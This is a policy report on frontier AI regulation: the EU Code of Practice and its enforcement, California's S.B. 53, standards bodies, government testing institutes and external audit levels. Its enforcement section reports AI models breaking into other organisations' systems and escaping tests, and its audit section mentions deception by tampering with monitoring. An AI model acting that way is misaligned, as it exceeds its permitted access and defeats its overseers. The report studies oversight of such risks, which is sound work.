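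### A model's path to release

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help any provider comply with Article 53, while the safety and security chapter concerns only Article 55. To see how the safety chapter works, suppose the $50 billion developer from the California example has signed the Code and is training a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon.

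Once the developer knows that training will pass 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission. It then has four weeks to confirm its Safety and Security Framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The framework divides risks into tiers, one of which might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help with a known pathogen. The developer must justify that boundary, describe the safeguards it would need there, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

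During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each doubling of computing power. Before release, it does a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides by its own criteria whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also consider the software and computing power that users will have, since a model with a search tool and hours to work can do more than the same model answering from memory.

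The developer then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining how it assessed and reduced the risks. After release, it must keep the report current and notify the office of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on their severity (Jones Day, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The theft of model weights can count as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike under California's law.

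Nobody has to approve the model before release. The AI Office can question the report, but the company still makes the first decision about its own risks, as it would under a voluntary framework.

The Code also leaves its wording open, requiring the framework to be "state-of-the-art" and the remaining risk "acceptable" without putting a number on either. The best defence of this is Schuett and colleagues' argument for abstract rules, that nobody yet knows enough to write good specific ones. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which makes loopholes harder to exploit. But a company that sincerely wants to comply still can't be sure it has done enough.

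### Who is responsible inside the company

In its October report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission has tried to reduce this uncertainty for Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. The provider must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its framework.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it at the example company |
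|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks of one's own work | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking what they do | A chief risk officer who has no products to launch |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process works | The head of internal audit |

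These people also need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. If a rival announces a launch and the head of research wants to skip a test, the chief risk officer, who has no product deadline to meet, can object. If managers ignore the objection, the head of internal audit can tell the board.

The report interprets the commitment as a court would interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: burdens should be proportionate, and rules should have a practical effect.

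The method could matter a good deal in practice. If a developer gives risk assurance to an auditor who reports to the head of research, it has filled the role on a literal reading. But the arrangement would probably fail, because assurance is meant to give the board a view that doesn't depend on the people who want to launch. Proportionality might let a small provider combine some jobs that a large company should separate. The report's recommendations include a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities, which should help companies comply and help the AI Office notice when they haven't.

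### What came from the companies

The Code's basic structure closely follows frameworks that companies had already published. Its risk tiers work like capability thresholds, and its Model Reports resemble the documents that several developers were releasing with new models. Anthropic already had an executive in charge of its own safety policy.

The companies' documents were less useful as a source for internal governance. Most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit, so Commitment 8 goes beyond what many companies had promised. For internal governance, the Code's drafters took account of practice in other safety-critical industries, and the Commission's report makes the same comparison. The Code also requires companies to address all four named risks, more than most had covered.

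Signatories also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it still has a version of that commitment in Europe, although Anthropic itself sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

The Code may keep borrowing from companies' practices, because it requires frameworks to keep up with the state of the art. If one developer finds a better safeguard, the AI Office can ask why the others don't use it. But if the leading companies all relaxed their practices, the same rule could weaken the Code unless the AI Office had its own view of good practice.

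### Who signed, and what they gained

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

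Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and thought other parts would harm innovation. Google signed despite worrying that the Code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. These objections suggest that the companies did not simply write the Code for themselves, though they may also have been using the objections to bargain over how strictly the Commission would apply it.

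Even without signing the Code, Meta must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, which it has to devise and defend itself. Signatories have a ready-made method and may face fewer audits and easier information requests, according to Muller and Teilhard De Chardin's *GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at the firm William Fry questioned how voluntary this makes the Code.

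Legal scholars disagree about whether signatories also get a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats compliance with the Code as enough to get one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only harmonised standards can confer it, because the Act merely lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The second reading seems better, since the Act uses different words for codes and standards. So if the AI Office doubts a signatory's safeguards, the company will have to defend them and can't just cite the fact that it signed.

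The Commission also used to have the power to give a code general validity across the EU, which could have extended it to companies like Meta. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk systems, removed this power but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

### One broken promise under two laws

The developer in the California example broke S.B. 53 by releasing its model after only one of the two outside tests it had promised, whether or not the second would have found anything. In the EU, skipping the second test would not automatically break the Act. The AI Office would have to decide whether the developer had still adequately assessed and reduced the risk. By skipping the test, the developer would have departed from its own framework, which the Code requires it to implement, so it could no longer rely fully on the Code to show that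 it had adequately assessed and reduced the risk.

| | California's S.B. 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| A strong framework that the developer breaks | A violation | A breach if the assessment or safeguards were inadequate |
| A weak framework that the developer follows | Probably lawful | Possibly a breach |
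| Who can examine the model | Nobody, under this law | The AI Office, or experts it appoints |
| Who can stop its release or sale | Nobody, under this law | The Commission |
| Maximum fine in the example | $2 million for two violations | $1.5 billion |

The EU's maximum fine would cost this company about 11 days' revenue, compared with 21 minutes' revenue in California. The EU fine is large enough to affect the company's decision about when to launch, but it is uncertain whether it would outweigh the value of launching before a rival.

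The two laws also give developers different incentives in wording their frameworks. In California, a developer lowers its legal risk by promising less. In the EU, a developer that replaced "two outside teams" with "appropriate outside testing" would have to record how and why it made the change, and the vaguer wording would be weaker evidence that it had met its duty. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid ambitious promises in the EU, provided that the AI Office can tell a good framework from a bad one.

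California's approach demands less of the government. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a promise without knowing much biology, but judging whether a safeguard is adequate requires experts and probably access to the model. The two laws may work better together, because the EU can push a developer to adopt a stronger framework, and if the developer publishes the same framework in California, it has a legal duty there to follow it.

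### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. In May, OpenAI had offered it access, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, as Landauro reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026).

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

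The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if those fail, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models, so that it can learn of breaches that providers don't report.

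The office made its first formal requests on 24 August. It required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined the informal talks to explain why. It also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, took the letters as a sign that the office expected providers to have used the year before enforcement to prepare their documents.

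In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission received both companies' answers on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

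Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any fines.

The outcome of a case could depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which might protect a company whose unreleased model escaped from a test. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from developing a model. If the exemption took priority, the AI Office would have little power over some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, while giving Article 55 priority would require companies to treat their own laboratories as a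 source of risk to the public. Neither reading is obviously right, so the EU's courts may have to decide.

### Enough people to judge the answers?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to figures a Commission official gave Soares. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

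The office could concentrate on a few companies. If 5 to 15 providers have models with systemic risk, 38 safety staff would be between two and eight people for each provider. That seems enough to read a company's reports, but may be too few to repeat its tests. If hundreds of models qualified, the office would have less than one person for each model. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because the few specialists the office needs can earn much more at the companies. The drafting experts thought the UK's institute had been better at hiring them.

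Having too few experts could have serious consequences. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several organisations and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Otherwise, the AI Office could end up in the same position as the FAA with the 737 MAX.

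Political pressure may also limit enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The withdrawal of a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and European businesses that depended on it would object too.

In the first four months of enforcement, the AI Office used its milder powers, including on companies that had ignored informal contact, and the two developers under most scrutiny replied. It is too early to say much about deterrence. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to fine it, and a case against an AI developer could take as long. Any improvement in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards this autumn could also have come from embarrassment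 over the incidents or from pressure in the United States.

A more informative test would be for the AI Office to evaluate a model itself and compare its findings with the provider's Model Report. If it found a serious risk that the provider had missed, this would be good evidence that the office has the expertise its flexible rules require. Companies would have less reason to make their reports accurate if the office never did such evaluations.

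## Technical standards and their legal weight

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Code of Practice specifies how many attempts an adequate test of a model requires, or how often a safeguard may fail. Technical standards specify details like these for lifts, toys and many other products. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained to the EU's ombudsman in February 2026.

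### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national body or a committee proposes a project, and the members vote on whether to start it. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it in response to comments. The national bodies then vote on the full draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A second vote on the final text often follows.

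Developing an ISO standard usually takes about three years. Most of the experts have other jobs, the main vote lasts twelve weeks, and the working group has to answer every comment. The drafters also look for consensus, which ISO defines as no important group continuing to oppose the draft on a substantial point. A determined minority can therefore slow a draft that most members support.

European standards go through similar steps, with extra steps at the start and end if they support a law. The Commission first sends a request that sets the scope, the deadline and the legal requirements to cover. Once the standard is finished, Commission staff check it against criteria such as whether its tests are reproducible and its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

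National standards bodies appoint the experts who sit on these committees, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. JTC 21, the European committee on AI, had over 160 participants at a meeting in Norway in May 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work and explain the law to the experts, but they do not draft or vote.

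### Managing a company and measuring a model

People use "AI standard" for documents that do very different jobs.

| Document | What it covers | Who checks | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification company | It has the required procedures and follows them |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Advice on finding and reducing risks | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds a check | The organisation has taken the advice |
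| A standard for measuring a model | How to run a test and report the result | Any laboratory that can repeat the test | How the model performed under stated conditions |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI risk management framework free of charge. The framework groups its advice to companies under four headings: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out where they could arise), measure (assess them) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Neither document sets a level of danger at which a company should hold back a model.

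ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form because it contains requirements that an auditor can check. An organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. But the organisation sets most of its own objectives and decides which of its activities the certificate will cover.

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an outside auditor had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Four months later it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The certificate was equally valid before and after that decision. It gave outsiders some useful evidence that Anthropic had an orderly way of making such decisions, but no information about how dangerous the model was or whether the safeguards would work.

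The developer in the California example, which released its model after one outside test instead of two, could probably keep its certificate too. An auditor might record that the company had not followed its own procedure and ask for a correction. The auditor would not try to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and certification under Responsible Care had the same limit.

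A standard for measuring the model itself is needed because laboratories can honestly report very different results for the same model. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while a second that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The model would cross a capability threshold of 50% only in the second laboratory. A standard could fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the way to report uncertainty. No recognised standard yet does this for the abilities that worry governments most.

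### Four routes to legal force

The presumption of conformity gives a standard the most legal weight, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes the company's compliance. It applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A recruitment software company that follows a cited standard on quality management still has to show by other means that its product is accurate and secure.

American statutes refer to standards more loosely. S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, but it doesn't require them to follow any particular one. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or a similar framework. This gives companies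 a legal reason to follow a voluntary guide, although the law mostly concerns harms such as deliberate discrimination rather than catastrophic misuse.

In a negligence case, a standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care, just as industry practice can. Following it would help a developer's case but would not be a complete defence.

Customers can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into a contract. This needs no legislation and can bind foreign suppliers, and a government that buys a lot of AI could do it quickly. But most buyers will insist only on standards that protect themselves, so contracts offer less protection against catastrophic misuse.

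### The European record

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025), the Commission sent them its request for standards in May 2023, about a year before the AI Act became law. It wanted the standards by April 2025. JTC 21's experts were therefore drafting technical requirements for a law whose text was still changing, and the Commission replaced the request with an amended one in 2025.

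JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, because the Commission found that the two texts define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its objectives very well and still put job applicants at risk of harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, EN 18286, although BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says that companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map the Act's obligations onto their existing system.

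In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By October the delay was serious enough for emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on it, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and save the comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

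EN 18286 met this target. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Others are further behind:

- The cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date.
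- The draft on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, went to enquiry the same month, more than 15 months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it for publication on 30 May 2027.
- The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also reached this stage only in May 2026.

The delay affected the law. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. ETUC reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the rules only once standards and other support were available. That would have let a private committee's timetable determine when a public law took effect. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026),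 cite the late standards as one reason the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

The original dates could have been kept despite the late standards, because a company may prove compliance in other ways and the Commission could have written its own "common specifications", a fallback the Act allows. The Commission told the ombudsman that it had no plans to write them, though it might issue guidance. Legislators decided that complying without standards would cost companies too much, so the public will wait up to 16 months longer for protection. Some systems may remain exempt for even longer. Legal 500 notes that the duties will apply to a system already on the market by the new date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate 2030 deadline.

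The new dates may also leave companies little time to apply the standards. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after it was adopted. If the Commission takes as long to cite the logging standard, companies will have about three months to use it before December 2027.

None of these standards would give a frontier developer a presumption of conformity for its duties on systemic risk, because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on the Code of Practice, which was ready three weeks before the duties began, and the duties started on time. This suggests that a law on fast-moving technology shouldn't depend on standards that don't exist yet, though comparing the Code with technical standards isn't entirely fair, since the Code is much less detailed and gives weaker legal protection.

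### Drafts for frontier models and agents

CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, handles much of the work on measuring frontier models in the United States. In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models. The draft deals with problems like the number of attempts in the example above. In February CAISI began an initiative on AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as sending emails or running code, rather than only answering questions. The initiative covers security, how an agent proves its identity and authority, and protocols that let agents from different companies work together. These are mostly guidelines and early projects, so nobody can yet be certified against them. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September also promised to help develop standards.

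ISO and the IEC are working on a series of standards for testing AI, including one on red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, publishes reports on subjects such as capability thresholds and outside assessments. It isn't a standards body and its reports have no formal status, but it can draft them well before a standards committee could produce its own text.

Company practice gets into standards partly because developers' employees sit on the committees, and few other people have tested a frontier model. NIST has also experimented with "zero drafts", which it writes with input from companies and others and then gives to a standards body as a starting point. The first draft tends to determine what later arguments are about, so whoever supplies it has an advantage. S.B. 53 adds to companies' influence because the "industry-consensus best practices" that a developer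 must address are partly practices it has agreed on with its rivals.

Sometimes a product becomes the standard before any standards committee meets. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation hosted by the Linux Foundation. The first version had no built-in way to check who was authorised to use a connection. Anthropic added one in March 2025, after developers had built many tools on the original. Releasing the protocol quickly was useful, but a committee with security experts might have noticed the gap earlier.

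### Are standards worth the trouble?

The AI Act took about three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, slightly less than the standard EN 18286 took from the Commission's request to its citation. The European record therefore offers little support for the claim, usually made by supporters of standards, that they are quicker than statutes. Voluntary guidance can be much faster. NIST produced its supplement on generative AI in about nine months, partly because nobody's legal position depended on the wording.

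The better argument for standards is that they provide a shared way to measure models. Without one, an auditor, a testing institute and a developer can examine the same model and get results that can't be compared. A law can require adequate testing, but legislatures are poorly suited to deciding details such as how many attempts a model should get.

Critics worry that companies will write the measures to suit themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the ombudsman that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission replied that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't verify either account, because the committee's records show only which national body appointed each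 expert and its code of conduct discourages participants from revealing each other's affiliations. Some "independents" may be consultants with industry clients, so the campaign group wants them to name their clients.

Other interests have some influence. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. But the EU gives the four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment a total of only about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards on every subject. A large developer could easily spend more on AI standards alone. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman,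 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. Publishing affiliations would cost little and would at least give people a shared set of facts to debate.

Critics also object to the price of standards. Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their texts, so a researcher may have to pay to find out what a certificate means. The EU's highest court reduced this problem in March 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, but not the drafts or the minutes, so the public sees the text only after the important decisions have been made. The ruling doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which is still sold because it isn't part of EU law.

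The most serious objection for frontier AI is that the science isn't ready. Many of today's tests are already too easy for current models, so a standard that fixed them in place could give developers legal protection based on results that no longer mean much. Standards bodies can revise their texts, and JTC 21 plans to begin new versions as soon as it publishes the first. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a cited standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation. But either remedy could easily come after the next model is released.

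Tests of AI systems can become obsolete, so standards bodies should be selective about what they standardise. Rules for reporting a test, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power available, should stay useful even after the test is obsolete. Definitions of an incident and formats for sharing evidence with an auditor should also stay useful. Pass marks for dangerous capabilities should wait. Until they are ready, a law that refers to standards needs a regulator with the power to decide that a company followed a standard but still didn't do enough.

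## Testing institutes, outside auditors and public research funding

Until a standard sets out how to measure a dangerous ability, testers have to choose their own methods. Most testers work for the developers. The rest work for a few government institutes and a small number of outside organisations, mostly nonprofits, which need the developers' permission to access an unreleased model.

### Two institutes and their agreements

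The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties or gives it powers. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but these have no legal force, and a company could withdraw from them.

CAISI, the American centre, is in a similar position. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 without changing its main work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 Congress had passed none of the proposals to give it a permanent legal basis. It is also exposed to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after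 four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. Government staff can test a model before and after its public release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model might do for a thief or a skilled user who got past its refusals. The tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

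NIST did not announce how long before a release CAISI receives a model, or whether a company has to respond to its findings, and mentioned only "voluntary product improvements". Companies might share more if they worried less about leaks. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential.

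### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second American arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, ideally defenders such as power grid operators, who could fix weak systems before attackers had a similar tool. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

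The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. If the NSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the government would have to either persuade the developer not to release it or use another power, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models the same month. The scheme also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

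Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. The administration said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the text, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration then refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

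Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But that reason doesn't justify hiding which companies take part, or what the government does when a model crosses the threshold.

### One outside test in detail

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. Sceptics could reasonably wonder whether this claim was marketing. The UK institute could help check it because it had early access to the model and, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, had run the same tests on other models since 2023.

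Many early evaluations simply asked a model questions as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has moved on to harder tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds, one of which requires a model to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this test before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts.

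Because these puzzles test one skill at a time and a real attack combines many, the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the results were still improving at that limit.

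Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, set at an industrial site. The institute warned that this was not very reassuring, because the model got stuck in the site's ordinary IT systems, so the test gave little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and instructions. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

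A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six could easily be chance, but the first success on the industrial site is harder to attribute to chance. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. A test report on a frontier model can therefore be out of date within weeks.

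The evaluation gave the public a comparison with other companies' models by a body with no product to sell, which Anthropic could not credibly provide alone. It also separated a well-supported claim (weak networks are at risk) from one that nobody had tested. But the published results cover what the model can do under instruction, not how well Anthropic's safeguards would stop a malicious customer or how well the company protects the model from theft. Anthropic also still decided who got the model.

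### Testing by permission

Critics worry that the institutes depend on developers' consent. A developer can stop cooperating after an embarrassing report, and testers who know this may soften their criticism. The developers that refuse may also be the ones that most need testing. Five large American developers had agreements with CAISI in May 2026, but Meta did not. If anyone can download a model, an institute can test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. However, it can do so only after the release, when nobody can recall the copies.

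The usual argument for voluntary testing is that companies tell more to an institute that cannot punish them. This is plausible for routine testing but much less convincing when a company is rushing to release a model and the institute wants more time, which is when the test matters most. A law could require developers to provide a model some weeks before release and leave the details to agreements, which would preserve most of the benefits of cooperation.

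The EU's AI Office has the power the UK institute lacks, but less experience testing models. It could gain a good deal by using the institute's methods, provided it also runs some tests of its own so that the two bodies don't miss the same problems.

### What an external audit examines

A test measures a model, whereas an audit can also check the company that develops it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed design for such audits so far. Several contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know auditing unusually well but also have a stake in the demand for it.

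In their design, auditors check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the overall risk. The company's best-known product might be well controlled while an internal model with more access to company systems is not. A small change, such as connecting the model to a new tool, could make an audited system riskier the day after the audit. Components that are safe on their own might be dangerous in combination. A company could also protect its public product well but leave the model weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model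 without the safeguards.

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish, so the paper defines four levels of assurance. The costs are its contributors' loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What could still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from the outside, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
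| 2, moderate | Months | Some inner workings of key systems, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

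In January 2026 the best existing assessments reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They might become so during 2027, but only with large investments soon.

The level of an audit matters in cases like the California example, where the developer released a model before its second outside team had finished testing. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so it might never learn about the unfinished testing. A level 2 auditor examines release checklists and decision records, and would probably find it. At the estimated minimum of $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost this company about ten minutes' revenue, so the scarce resources are access and qualified people rather than money.

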